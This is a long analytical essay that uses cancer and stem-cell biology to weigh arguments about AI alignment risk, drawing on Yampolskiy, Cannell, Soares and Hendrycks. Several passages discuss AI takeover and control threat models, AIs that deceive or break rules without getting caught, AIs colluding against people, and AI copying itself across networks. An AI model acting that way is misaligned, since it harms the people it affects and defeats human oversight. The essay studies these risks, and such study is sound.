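Natural selection has refined the body's defences against cancer over a long time, but it is slow and wasteful, and it acts only weakly on diseases that mostly come late in life. A defence that arises in one person's cells can't spread to everyone else alive, whereas a developer who finds a flaw in a model can correct every copy.

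The body also has a handicap that AI doesn't have to share. Many of its cells must keep dividing to keep it alive, and every division is a chance for a faster-growing clone to appear. Heart muscle cells hardly ever divide, and cancers of heart muscle are extremely rare. An agent that can't copy itself may do serious damage, but it can't multiply as a tumour does. The swarms post matches cancer closely partly because it assumes robots that build robots.

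Cells only have to control their equals, which is a large advantage that AI developers may lack. Yampolskiy says that people have never managed to make a safe human either, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. But humans have roughly similar power, so a group can control any one of them, and he expects this to stop working with a machine far more intelligent than people. The argument from favourable conditions is much stronger when it rests on this difference than when it rests on genomes or age.

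Human cancer rates should worry anyone who thinks that parts with the same instructions will stay aligned by themselves. To predict that AI will fail more often than cells, we would have to know how much each difference between them matters, which we can't learn from the cancer rate.

### If one failure is enough

Yampolskiy's own case for alarm is more general and doesn't rest on cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued that cybersecurity experts try to reduce the number of successful attacks because people can recover from most of them, whereas a single failure of a superintelligent system might be a catastrophe with no recovery. AI safety would therefore have to prevent every failure, which they considered unachievable. Yampolskiy repeats the point in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) as a "Fundamental Thesis of Security"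 that every security system will eventually fail, and if yours hasn't, "just wait longer".

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Roman Yampolskiy said that mathematical proofs about software might make us 99.9 percent sure that it is safe. More resources could bring us closer to 100 percent, he said, but never all the way, so a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into trouble.

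That is about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, roughly three hundred times the number of cell divisions in a human life. If each decision were as safe as a cell division, with one disaster in twenty quadrillion, the system would still have about 160 disasters in the century. Keeping the chance of any disaster to 1 percent would require each decision to be about sixteen thousand times safer than a cell division.

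*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, breaks the interview down into premises. One is that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. Another, which Yampolskiy left unstated, is that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. The second premise is hard to dispute, but the first is too strong, because most bugs aren't disasters, just as most mutations never lead to cancer. Fridman similarly objected that it is a big leap from unintended behaviour to hurting billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do, and that today's failures are small because today's systems are limited.

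The argument seems to work for disasters even without the premise about bugs. If the yearly chance of a disaster stays constant above zero, the chance of at least one disaster climbs towards 100 percent over the years, just as the tiny risk per cell division adds up over a lifetime. At 1 percent a year, it reaches 63 percent after a century and 99.996 percent after a thousand years.

### When the rate falls

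The weak point is the assumption that the chance stays the same. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a disaster in the first year, *p*₂ the chance in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The chance of never having a disaster is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

and this product stays above zero whenever the yearly risks add up to a finite total and none of them is 100 percent. The total risk also can't be larger than that sum. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the sum is

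1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + 0.125% + … = 2%

The exact chance that a disaster ever happens is 1.99 percent. Adding up the yearly risks gives 2 percent, which is a slight overcount.

A falling rate isn't enough by itself, since it has to fall fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and a disaster is certain in the end. This is the chance of at least one disaster in each case:

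| Yearly risk | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every year | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

The middle row shows that a disaster can be "certain in the end" and still be extremely far off. With those yearly risks, it would take about 10³⁰ years for a disaster to become more likely than not, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old.

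These are risks per year, and the number of AI decisions per year is likely to grow. If that number doubled every year, the risk per decision would have to fall to a quarter of the previous year's level for the yearly risk to halve. After ten years, the risk per decision would have to be about a millionth of what it was at the start. The human body doesn't show how to achieve this, because a person's yearly risk of cancer mostly rises with age.

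Yampolskiy accepts that we can get ever closer to 100 percent, so the mathematical reply doesn't contradict him on that point. But he doubts we can do it fast enough or for long enough. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he says that developers can make AI more capable just by spending more on computing, while ten times the money for safety research doesn't produce ten times the safety. If each halving of the risk cost twice as much as the one before, a developer who halved it every year would be spending about a thousand times as much after ten years. He also expects defenders to keep up "for a while" and then fall behind as the machines become much smarter than them. The yearly risk would then eventually rise, and low risk in the early years wouldn't keep the total risk low.

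### What could bring the rate down

The most obvious way is to add layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a safety technique that fails 1 percent of the time. If five such techniques fail independently and a disaster requires all five to fail at once, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. Each new layer divides the risk by a hundred, so adding one every six or seven years would lower the risk as fast as halving it every year. The colon is protected in much the same way, because a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. The calculation no longer holds if one flaw can defeat several layers together.

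Better design might help without adding layers. Growth signals puzzle biologists because a cancer cell can exploit any molecule that makes cells divide. *Signalling architectures can prevent cancer evolution* argues that a suitable arrangement of signals can stop cancer from evolving. A developer could similarly try to arrange an AI agent's permissions so that the agent gains nothing by abusing them.

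Developers can also restore an agent to an earlier, tested state, which a body can't do with an old cell line. Regular resets would keep the slow drift that the swarms post warns about from adding risk as an agent ages, but they wouldn't make a new agent any safer than the last one. They are also no use for a system that has to keep what it learns. *Designing for perpetual control* is about such machines, which keep changing themselves in response to the world. If only a tiny fraction of the possible changes are safe, such a machine will presumably make an unsafe one eventually.

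Engineers usually bring failure rates down by learning from accidents, as they did with aircraft. This requires accidents that people survive and take seriously. Yampolskiy accepts that AI accidents so far have been survivable, but he argues that they act like vaccines, because people see that a minor accident did little harm and carry on. He also objects to the hope that AI will do the safety work itself, because the AI checking a new system is also software that somebody has to check first.

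Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should ever build general superintelligence and that people should instead use narrow AI systems for particular problems. In the sum, a permanent ban that worked would set all the later risks from superintelligence to zero. He says developers' current measures make AI "safer, not safe" and only buy time.

The swarms post sets a more modest goal. It concludes that there is probably no way to avoid thought cancer permanently, but that people might build a system that prevents it "long enough for most practical purposes". A constant risk of one in ten thousand a year would be low enough for many purposes, since it adds up to only about 1 percent over a century. Similarly, most people who never get a cancer diagnosis had cells that could still have become cancerous, but they died of something else first.

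## The case for judging by the survival of the lineage

Every human body dies, with or without cancer, but people have not died out. They have children first, and a parent's tumour almost never spreads to a child. So we could judge the body's defences by whether a lineage, meaning a line of ancestors and descendants, survives, instead of by what happens to one cell or one person. By that measure, cancer looks much less alarming than a lifetime risk of four in ten suggests. Animals have had cancer for about as long as they have existed, and it has not wiped them out.

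### Three lessons from cancer

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on 30 July 2014, lists cancer among the traps for cooperators. In a forum discussion that began three days later, one commenter drew three lessons from the cancer example.

The commenter found it depressing that billions of years of evolution haven't produced an immune system that reliably stops cancer. But the commenter also found it encouraging that animals have survived cancer all that time, and didn't think this was luck. If cancer kills one person's body, two or three independent bodies may live on with many of the same genes and ideas, so much of what that person valued survives.

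The last lesson, about Alexander's remedy, was "much more depressing". Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that serves human values and is strong enough to stop anyone from gaining by sacrificing those values. The commenter compared this to replacing all the animals in the world with one giant organism. The giant might be better at fighting cancer, with a bigger immune system and no energy wasted on rivals. But a single defeat would be permanent, and whatever overthrew the giant would rule in its place.

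"Billions of years" overstates cancer's age. *Oncogenic processes* (2024), a review of cancer's role in animal evolution, dates cancer to the end of the Precambrian, a little over half a billion years ago, when multicellular organisms arose. For animals that breed every year, this is still hundreds of millions of generations, so the correction only slightly weakens the encouraging lesson.

The commenter called the winning strategy "group selection", a term with a bad history in biology. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes biologists who expected animals to limit their breeding for the good of their group. When an experiment selected for small groups, the animals evolved to eat each other's young. A body is a safer example than a group of animals, because its cells are close copies of each other and most can't leave descendants. Selection among bodies is ordinary natural selection.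 But the experiment is still a reason to be careful about judging by lineages, since a group can survive by means that its members would hate.

### What extra bodies are worth

If each of *M* groups has an independent 40 percent chance of being lost, the chance of losing them all is 0.4^M. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.6^M.

| Separate groups (M) | At least one lost, at 40% each | All lost, at 40% each | All lost, at 17% each |
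|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 78% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 1.0% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.01% | 0.000002% |

The 40 percent is the American risk of a cancer diagnosis, which most patients survive. The last column uses 17 percent, roughly the risk of dying of cancer, which is closer to what the commenter meant by losing a body. Either way, a few independent copies turn a common disaster into a rare one. (A defect that the groups share would spoil the multiplication.)

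Adding groups makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. Extra groups are therefore a protection only if the survivors can carry on without the lost group. If one lost group can bring down the rest, three groups that each have an independent 40 percent chance of failing would have a 78 percent chance of total loss, compared with 40 percent for a single group.

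The table also covers only one round of risk. Suppose ten groups each face the 40 percent chance of loss in every generation, and nobody replaces the ones that are lost. The chance that none is left after ten generations is 94 percent. If the survivors bring the number back up to ten before each new generation, that chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Animals are still here because they reproduce, and having many bodies at one moment would not have been enough.

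### Cannell's standard

Jacob Cannell's forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) is the most developed defence of judging by the survival of the lineage. It is about brains and genes and doesn't discuss cancer.

Cannell was answering an argument by the AI researcher Nate Soares. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a follow-up to the post, quotes it at length. Soares argues that natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, and did so by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. When their descendants became clever enough to understand what these drives were for, they invented condoms instead of trying to spread their genes. An AI trained towards some goal might likewise seem to share it until its abilities leap ahead, and then turn out to have a different goal. Soares calls such a leap a "sharp left turn".

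Cannell replied that Soares was criticising a detail of the design and ignoring the result. Humans are more than ten thousand times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by copies of their genes. If big brains tended to ruin the lineages that had them, Cannell would expect to find traces of other clever species that stopped reproducing, such as the ruins of cities built by ancient relatives of the elephant, but nobody has found any. The mechanisms that make brains promote the spread of genes fail in many individuals, perhaps in most, but Cannell considers this "completely irrelevant at the species level". Selection even depends on such failures, because a species in which every individual reproduced equally would not evolve.

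This standard extends easily to cancer, though Cannell did not apply it there. A fatal tumour is a failure in one individual, and about eight billion people are alive despite all such failures, so by this standard the body's cells count as aligned.

The extended argument has better evidence than the original. Humans are the only species known to have reached human intelligence, and one of Cannell's critics pointed out that the absence of ruins may only mean such intelligence is rare. Cancer, however, occurs in every branch of multicellular life, so a great many lineages have survived despite it. But we see only the lineages that survived, and a species that cancer helped drive extinct would probably leave no sign of the cause.

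### What is left to count as a failure

Several people objected in the comments that almost nothing could fail Cannell's test. One wrote that if you define a search's goal as whatever extreme result it produced, misalignment is impossible. In this critic's view, natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the species, and doesn't search for large populations.

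The critic's example was a gene whose carriers have slightly more young than their neighbours, although each copy slightly reduces the number of young that every member of the species has, carriers included. Suppose, for illustration, that carriers have 5 percent more young than non-carriers, and that the gene's spread gradually lowers everyone's number of young, with the drop reaching 10 percent when all carry it. The gene would go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 190 generations. By then, a previously stable population would be shrinking by more than 5 percent a generation, and nothing in this process would stop it from dying out.

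A driver mutation in a tumour spreads in much the same way, at the expense of the body that all the cells depend on. Cannell replied that selection among larger units counteracts such genes, citing defences against retroviruses, which insert themselves into a genome. The critic thought selection between species was far too weak to matter much. Cannell's reply is stronger for cancer than for the critic's gene, because in cancer the larger units are whole bodies, which are far more numerous than species and replace each other much faster.

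Another commenter pointed out that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score on the critic's measure, relative frequency, if all ten survivors carried it. That seems a fair objection to using the measure to judge success, but it doesn't show that natural selection avoids such outcomes.

When pressed, Cannell said that misalignment between the parts of a system always exists, and that it counts as an alignment failure only if the species goes extinct or comes close to it. By this standard, even a future with several million humans, around 99.9 percent fewer than today's eight billion, would be a partial success. Cannell was discussing what would count as success for evolution and wasn't recommending such a future.

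Another commenter guessed that the future would hold about 1 percent of what a perfectly aligned humanity could have achieved by evolution's standard, and considered that a failure. Cannell answered that nobody calls the world's richest people failures at getting rich, although they own perhaps a thousandth of the largest possible fortune. Cannell added that the usual warning about AI is that it will kill everyone, not that people will miss out on 99 percent of what they might have had.

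Survival of the lineage is a good standard for judging whether AI will cause human extinction, but it is useless for nearly everything else. Cancer passes this test even though it kills about ten million people a year, and an AI that killed a million people would pass too. Most people would want an alignment test that counts individual deaths.

Other critics thought it was too early to judge. Humans might some day move their minds into computers and give up DNA, or wipe themselves out with their own weapons. Cannell refused to count these possibilities as evidence, because they haven't happened, and said that predicting doom in order to argue for doom is circular. That is correct, but past success is weak evidence about what will happen when abilities grow well beyond anything in the record. The cancer record has less of this problem. Tumours don't become more capable from one century to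 the next, because each one starts from a normal cell and usually dies with its host.

The objection that seems hardest to answer is that lineage survival was an easy target to hit. Natural selection produces it automatically, since organisms that leave more offspring replace those that leave fewer. No such automatic process makes machines serve human ethics. Cannell replied that technology evolves too, as successful ideas spread among developers whose own values come from thousands of years of cultural evolution. But an idea can spread because it makes money or wins wars, even if it isn't good for people.

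### Many AI systems, one civilisation

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) includes a table that contrasts two accounts of the danger from AI, which differ on whether to picture AI as one system or as many. In the account Hendrycks rejects, the only AI that matters is the one in the leading laboratory's server room, any misalignment leads to doom, and safety requires a single airtight solution. In his "evolutionary" account, many AI agents act in the world at once and some misalignment is inevitable, so people should reduce the risks with a variety of social and technical measures.

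The evolutionary account fits what we know about cancer, since bodies never get rid of all their faulty cells, yet many people live long lives. Hendrycks doesn't call the inevitable misalignment manageable, although there would be little point in reducing the risks if it weren't. But he argues in the paper that companies will copy whichever AIs get the best results, including those that deceive or break rules without getting caught, until people become a "second-class species". AI lineages could then flourish while the human lineage declined, so anyone who judges AI by the survival of lineages has to specify which lineages count.

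There is a reasonable case for treating AI systems as separate bodies. Different companies and countries build them, and if one company's model goes wrong, its owner can shut it down while the others keep running. A competitor can take over the work, much as survivors refill a population. The other systems may also help contain the faulty one. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that band together against any AI that tries to seize power, as people have often done against would-be dictators. He thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with different goals would be less risky than a single powerful one.

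Hendrycks points out that the Leviathan works only as long as no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and that power tends to concentrate. The cooperating AIs could also collude against people, in which case having helped them cooperate would be catastrophic. Another forum commenter doubts that having many systems helps in the long run, because the most power-seeking parts of each system may gradually come to dominate it. The number of systems would then affect only how soon the world was lost. Something similar happens in bodies, where faster-growing clones of cells arise as people age. But each child starts from a single fertilised egg, so it leaves behind nearly all of its parents' mutated clones. A line of AI systems would need a comparable fresh start, which it doesn't get if each version passes its memory and habits to the next.

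The case against treating AI systems as separate bodies is that the people they could harm all live in one civilisation. A tumour normally stays in the body where it began, whereas an AI can act through networks that reach almost everyone and may be able to copy itself to other computers. If one AI system could destroy civilisation, nine well-behaved ones would help only if they could stop it in time.

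Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of a disaster over some period. If each disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. If any one disaster would end civilisation, the chance of losing everything is 9.6 percent.

Both calculations can be right, for failures of different sizes. When an AI agent deletes a company's files or breaks into another firm's computers, civilisation goes on and people can repair the damage, so the calculation that counts bodies is the right comparison. For a failure that could kill everyone or put people permanently out of power, *M* is one, however many developers or AI systems there are. Anyone reassured by the survival of animals despite cancer is therefore relying on AI failures staying small enough for people outside them to survive and rebuild.

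One reply to the commenter with the three lessons suggested closed borders, so that a social "cancer" in one country couldn't spread to the others. This would make civilisation more like a population of bodies. But the borders would have to stop software as well as people, and a country that kept out foreign AI might fall behind those that didn't. Hendrycks expects this kind of competition to weaken safety measures in general.

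The commenter may also have underrated the single giant organism. There has never been one, so we have no biological evidence of how it would fare. Somebody in the same discussion wrote that in the history of life "nothing ever 'wins'", and another participant answered that it would be overconfident to conclude that nothing ever will. A system that can fail only once may still never fail if its risk falls fast enough. If its yearly risk started at 1 percent and kept halving, its chance of ever failing would be about 2 percent. Three independent groups with a 40 percent risk each would have a 6.4 percent chance of all failing in a single round. But nobody knows how to build a single system with those odds, and if the estimate turned out to be wrong, no other group would be left to start again.

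## What counts as one trial: a cell division, a stem-cell division or a life

The optimist arrives at one cancer in twenty quadrillion cell divisions by counting all 10¹⁶ divisions in a human life as chances for a cancer to start. Very few are, because most produce cells that die long before a mistake could grow into a tumour.

### Where the ten quadrillion divisions go

According to *The "telomereless" erythrocytes and telomere-length dependent erythropoiesis*, red blood cells account for 65 percent of the cells that the body replaces each day, and neutrophils, a common kind of white blood cell, account for another 18 percent. ScienceAlert reported that cells other than blood and gut cells make up less than 2 percent. Blood cells live for three to 120 days and cells lining the gut usually live for less than a week, Mark Fischetti wrote in Scientific American. A mature red blood cell has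 no nucleus, so it has no DNA to mutate and can't divide again.

The cells that produce these short-lived cells can mutate, but a cancer usually needs several mutations in the same line of cells, and a line that will be gone in four months has almost no time to collect them. Stem cells are more dangerous because they stay in the tissue and pass on their mutations for decades. As *Mathematical models of tissue stem and transit target cell divisions* recounts, the biologist John Cairns suggested that separating long-lived stem cells from short-lived daughters gives tissues a lower risk of cancer than their total number of divisions would imply. He also suggested that a dividing stem cell might keep the old strands of DNA and leave the new strands, which have more copying errors, to the daughter that will soon die.

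In blood, cell divisions far outnumber stem-cell divisions. By one estimate, a person has 135 million blood stem cells, and each divides about once a month. That makes 4.4 million stem-cell divisions a day, while the body produces roughly 300 billion blood cells. Each stem-cell division must therefore lead to about 67,000 finished cells, which takes sixteen rounds of doubling, with half of all the divisions in the last round.

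Suppose blood cells lived half as long, and the body made up for it by adding a seventeenth round of cell division. The total number of divisions in the body would nearly double, so the cancer rate per division would fall by nearly half. But the stem cells would divide as often as before, and the person would be no less likely to get cancer.

A mutation could in principle make a short-lived cell start renewing itself like a stem cell, which is a reason to give its divisions a little weight, though less than a stem cell's.

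### Thirty-one tissues

The blood estimate comes from a 2015 study by the mathematician Cristian Tomasetti and the cancer geneticist Bert Vogelstein, both at Johns Hopkins University. They asked why some tissues get cancer much more often than others. Almost 7 percent of Americans get lung cancer, but fewer than one in 100,000 get cancer in the cartilage of the voice box. Smoking, sunlight and viruses explain only some of these differences. The lining of the small intestine is exposed to far more harmful chemicals than the brain is, yet it gets cancer only a third as often.

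Tomasetti and Vogelstein suspected that much of the difference came from random copying errors in stem cells. They searched the literature for estimates of how many stem cells each tissue has and how often they divide, and found enough data for 31 types of cancer. BioNumbers' *Lifetime cancer incidence and parameters related to the normal stem cells* records that they assumed a life of eighty years and used American cancer risks. They plotted each tissue's lifetime number of stem-cell divisions against its lifetime cancer risk, both on scales where each step multiplies the value by ten. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

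Their data make it easy to work out a rate for one tissue. *Vogelstein Table S1* (arq5x, 2015), a copy of the data that a GitHub user posted, gives the colon and rectum 200 million stem cells, each dividing 73 times a year, or 5,840 times in eighty years:

200 million stem cells × 5,840 divisions ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² stem-cell divisions

The lifetime risk of colorectal cancer in the table is 4.8 percent. Dividing that by the number of stem-cell divisions gives a rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one cancer in about 24 trillion stem-cell divisions. That is about 800 times the rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for all divisions in the body.

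The colon doesn't seem to be a special case. Stem-cell divisions in all the tissues in the table, counting each tissue once, add up to about 7 × 10¹², less than a thousandth of 10¹⁶. This is only a rough total for the body, partly because the table leaves out the breast and the prostate. Still, it suggests that a factor of about a thousand in the optimist's figure comes from divisions that had almost no chance of starting a cancer.

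One failure in 24 trillion is still extremely rare, so an optimist who claims only that cells are reliable can accept a count of trials a thousand times smaller. But counting stem-cell divisions also inflates the number of trials. In each crypt of the colon, some stem cells die out and others take their place. Calabrese and Shibata report that, about every eight years, the descendants of a single stem cell take over the whole crypt. Mutations in the other lines vanish with them, so most stem-cell divisions leave nothing behind in the long run.

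Calabrese and Shibata also count by crypt. The colon has about 15 million crypts, and they assume a 5 percent risk of colorectal cancer by age 100. At that rate, 100 people would have five cancers among their 1.5 billion crypts.

| Trial | Trials per person | Rate of colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell division | 1.2 trillion | 1 in 24 trillion |
| Crypt, followed for life | 15 million | 1 in 300 million |
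| Life | 1 | 1 in 20 |

### What the correlation shows

Squaring the correlation of 0.80 gives about 0.65, and Tomasetti and Vogelstein concluded that stem-cell divisions could explain 65 percent of the differences in cancer risk among tissues. They attributed this part to "bad luck". The 65 percent is a share of the differences between tissues, not of cancers, so it does not mean that two thirds of cancers are bad luck. The Scientist's *DNA replication errors contribute to cancer risk* says that some media reports misrepresented the result.

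If a pollutant made every tissue's cancer risk ten times higher, every point on the graph would move up by the same distance and the correlation would still be 0.80. Yet the pollutant would cause nine in ten cancers. *Commonly used estimates of the genetic contribution to disease* criticizes "explained" variance more generally as a poor way to tell people about causes of disease.

The table contains a real case of this. It lists the same number of stem-cell divisions for smokers' and non-smokers' lungs, but smokers' risk of the main type of lung cancer is 8.1 percent, 18 times the non-smokers' 0.45 percent. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*, explain why the correlation can't separate luck from outside causes. Smoke and other carcinogens cause mutations of their own, which also spread through cell division, so a tissue that divides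 a lot is more exposed to both kinds of mutation.

Wu and colleagues estimate that copying errors alone account for at most 10 to 30 percent of cancers. One of their methods uses the patterns that different causes of mutation leave in a tumour's DNA. If copying errors cause a share *p* of a cancer's mutations, and the cancer needs *n* driver mutations, then copying errors supply all the drivers in a share *pⁿ* of cases. If copying errors cause half the mutations and the cancer needs three drivers, that share is one in eight.

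In a later study of 32 cancers, Tomasetti and his colleagues attributed 66 percent of the mutations to copying errors. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' estimate, which is a share of cancers rather than mutations. If 66 percent of mutations are copying errors and a cancer needs three mutations, copying errors alone would cause about 29 percent of cancers, which is within Wu and colleagues' range. The two teams still disagree about the mutations. For lung cancer, Tomasetti's team put the share from copying errors at 33.4 percent, while Wu and colleagues put it at 3.6 percent. Tomasetti's team calculated the share by subtracting all the known outside and inherited causes, so it includes mutations from any undiscovered cause.

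It is also unclear how much of the correlation is due to cell division. *Statistical interpretations and new findings on Variation in Cancer Risk Among Tissues* (2015) reanalysed the data and attributed about half of the variation to tissue size, since a bigger tissue has more places for a cancer to start.

The best evidence that division matters comes from comparing tissues with the same inherited defect. People with familial adenomatous polyposis carry the mutation in both the colon and the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. They get colorectal cancer about 30 times as often as duodenal cancer, and the colon has about 150 times as many stem-cell divisions. Mice with mutations in the same gene get more tumours in the small intestine than in the colon, and their stem cells divide more there. More division therefore seems to bring more cancer, although in people the difference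 in cancer rates is much smaller than the difference in divisions.

Dividing risk by stem-cell divisions gives very different rates for different tissues:

| Cancer | Stem-cell divisions per life | Lifetime risk | Risk per stem-cell division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small intestine | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.07% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Colon and rectum | 1.2 × 10¹² | 4.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Lung, non-smokers | 9.3 × 10⁹ | 0.45% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
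| Testicular germ cell | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 0.37% | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Lung, smokers | 9.3 × 10⁹ | 8.1% | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Gallbladder | 7.8 × 10⁷ | 0.28% | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A stem-cell division in the gallbladder is about fifteen thousand times as likely to start a cancer as one in the small intestine. Some of this difference must be error in the estimates, because stem cells are hard to count, but the pattern is systematic. *Lack of Correlation between Stem-Cell Proliferation and Radiation- or Smoking-Associated Cancer Risk* (Little, Hendry and Puskin, 2016) compared the data with a standard model in which cells collect several mutations and multiply faster after each one. In that model, risk should rise in proportion to the number of stem cells, and roughly with the cube of the number of times each one divides. In the 31 tissues, risk rose only with about the square root of each of these two numbers.

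The model and the data conflict if we assume that every tissue needs the same number of mutations, but Little and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The tissues with the most divisions may also have better protection. Kokko and Hochberg (2015), in *Towards cancer-aware life-history modelling*, describe a reanalysis in which cancer risk levelled off in tissues with more than about a billion divisions. They take this as a sign that natural selection has either protected such tissues or limited their size.

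Tomasetti and Vogelstein also scored each cancer by how high its risk was relative to its number of stem-cell divisions, and expected outside causes to matter most for cancers with high scores. Little and colleagues tested this by comparing the score, and several other measures of stem-cell division, with the known cancer risks from radiation and smoking. Only one of 37 comparisons showed a statistically significant link.

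### The last divisions are the dangerous ones

The rate isn't constant within a single tissue either. The equation from Calabrese and Shibata that showed how much protection each required mutation gives also shows how the risk builds up with age:

P = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − u)^d)^k)^S

By the age of eighty, a line of stem cells in the colon has divided about 7,300 times (*d*). At a mutation rate *u* of three in a million, the line has a 2.2 percent chance of having any particular one of the mutations needed for cancer, and about a one in ten billion chance of having all six (*k*). With 120 million such lines (*S*), the risk that at least one has become cancerous is 1.2 percent.

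By the age of a hundred, the same values give 4.6 percent, close to the 5 percent that Calabrese and Shibata use. Changing only the age, and with it *d*, gives this:

| Age | Stem-cell divisions in the colon so far | Chance of cancer so far | Chance per division so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.0003% | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 40 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.02% | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 60 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 0.22% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
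| 80 | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.2% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Between the ages of twenty and eighty, the number of divisions grows fourfold and the risk of cancer grows almost four-thousandfold. A division between the ages of sixty and eighty is about 3,200 times as likely to complete a cancer as one before the age of twenty, so the lifetime average doesn't represent the risk per division in either period.

The growth is so steep because the same line of cells has to collect all six mutations. While mutations are rare, the equation is close to

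P ≈ S × (u × d)^k

Doubling the number of cells, *S*, doubles the risk, but doubling the number of divisions per cell, *d*, multiplies the risk by almost 2⁶, or 64. The total number of divisions is the same in both cases, so even a perfect count of stem-cell divisions wouldn't be enough to predict the risk.

In Calabrese and Shibata's equation, cancer risk is much more sensitive to how often stem cells divide than to the number of crypts. In one study, the tallest fifth of women had 1.8 times the colon cancer risk of the shortest fifth. In the equation, a longer colon would need 80 percent more crypts to produce that difference. Inflammatory bowel disease also raises the risk, and they modelled it as stem cells that divide more often. A 10 percent increase in the division rate multiplied the risk by 1.8.

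In actual cancer records, risk also rises steeply with age. *Cancer Evolution* traces the multi-step idea back to 1953, when Nordling noticed that cancer incidence rises with roughly the sixth power of age and proposed that cancer requires six separate steps. *A Simple 3-Parameter Model for Cancer Incidences* looked at American cancer records for people between forty and eighty. In most tissues, risk rose much more steeply with the divisions that accumulated with age than with differences in the number of divisions between tissues.

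### Is division the right thing to count?

All of these calculations assume that cancer is mainly a matter of waiting for mutations. James DeGregori, whose book has the foreword by Weinberg, thinks this gets the main cause wrong. In his theory, adaptive oncogenesis, the state of the tissue around a mutated cell matters most.

His argument begins with the observation that mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs), pancreatic cancer and colorectal cancer all become more common with age in much the same way. According to the University of Colorado Cancer Center's *God doesn't play dice. Does cancer?* (2019), these cancers take on average one, four and eleven mutations respectively. In the simple equation, doubling a person's age would roughly double the risk of a cancer that needs one mutation, but would multiply the risk of a cancer that needs eleven by about two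 thousand. The number of stem cells also seems not to matter, although a tissue with thousands of times more of them should get cancer earlier.

Rozhok and DeGregori (2019), in *A generalized theory of age-dependent carcinogenesis*, used repeated random simulations to test whether the accumulation of mutations could by itself produce such similar curves from such different tissues. They concluded that it couldn't. The curves do come out alike if cancer-causing mutations are a handicap in young tissue and an advantage in old tissue. DeGregori compares the mutated cells to the black moths of England, which were easy prey on pale trees until soot darkened the bark. On this account, a young body may contain plenty of cells with dangerous mutations, but their healthy neighbours outcompete them. Ageing or smoking then changes the tissue, and the mutated cells begin to outcompete the healthy ones.

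Experiments on mice give mixed support to DeGregori's view. Parikh, Shuck and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced inflammation and attenuated tumor suppressor pathways*, switched on the same cancer-causing form of the gene *Kras* in the lungs of young and old mice. After six weeks the old mice had more benign tumours than the young ones. They also developed more advanced tumours and died sooner. DeGregori would predict this, since only the age of the tissue differed. But Shuldiner, Karmakar and colleagues (2025), in *Aging represses oncogenic KRAS-driven lung tumorigenesis and alters tumor suppression*, found that ageing held back lung tumours driven by the same gene. So the age of a tissue clearly matters, but a mutated cell isn't always more dangerous in old tissue.

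*Molecular Biology and Evolution of Cancer* describes work showing that age-related inflammation weakens the cells that produce B cells, a type of white blood cell, and so changes which mutants among these precursor cells do well.

Defenders of the standard account have an answer to the puzzle about age. *The Erlang distribution approximates the age distribution of incidence* shows that a model in which driver mutations arrive at random, but at a constant average rate, can reproduce the age curves of every type of cancer, including childhood cancers. In this model, an average person would need between 73 and 324 years to collect enough driver mutations, depending on the cancer, so most people die of something else first. A cancer that needs many mutations can have the same age curve as one that needs few, as long as its mutations arrive faster. But a model that allows a different rate for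 each cancer will fit a great many curves, as Calabrese and Shibata admitted about their own equation.

Their stronger evidence is the number of mutations found in tumours. Most colorectal cancers have less than one mutation per 100,000 letters of DNA. A normal stem cell that divided every four days for seventy years would have about 0.65 per 100,000. So a normal cell can become cancerous within a lifetime without an unusual mutation rate. But this shows only that there is time for the mutations to occur, which DeGregori doesn't deny. He accepts that chance plays a major part in which individuals get cancer.

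If he is right, a cell division isn't the natural trial, because a year in a healthy young tissue and a year in a damaged old one carry very different risks, even with the same number of divisions and the same mutated cells. He calls youth "powerfully tumor suppressive", which would mean that a lifetime average overstates the risk in young bodies and understates it in old ones.

### Cells that lose touch with the body

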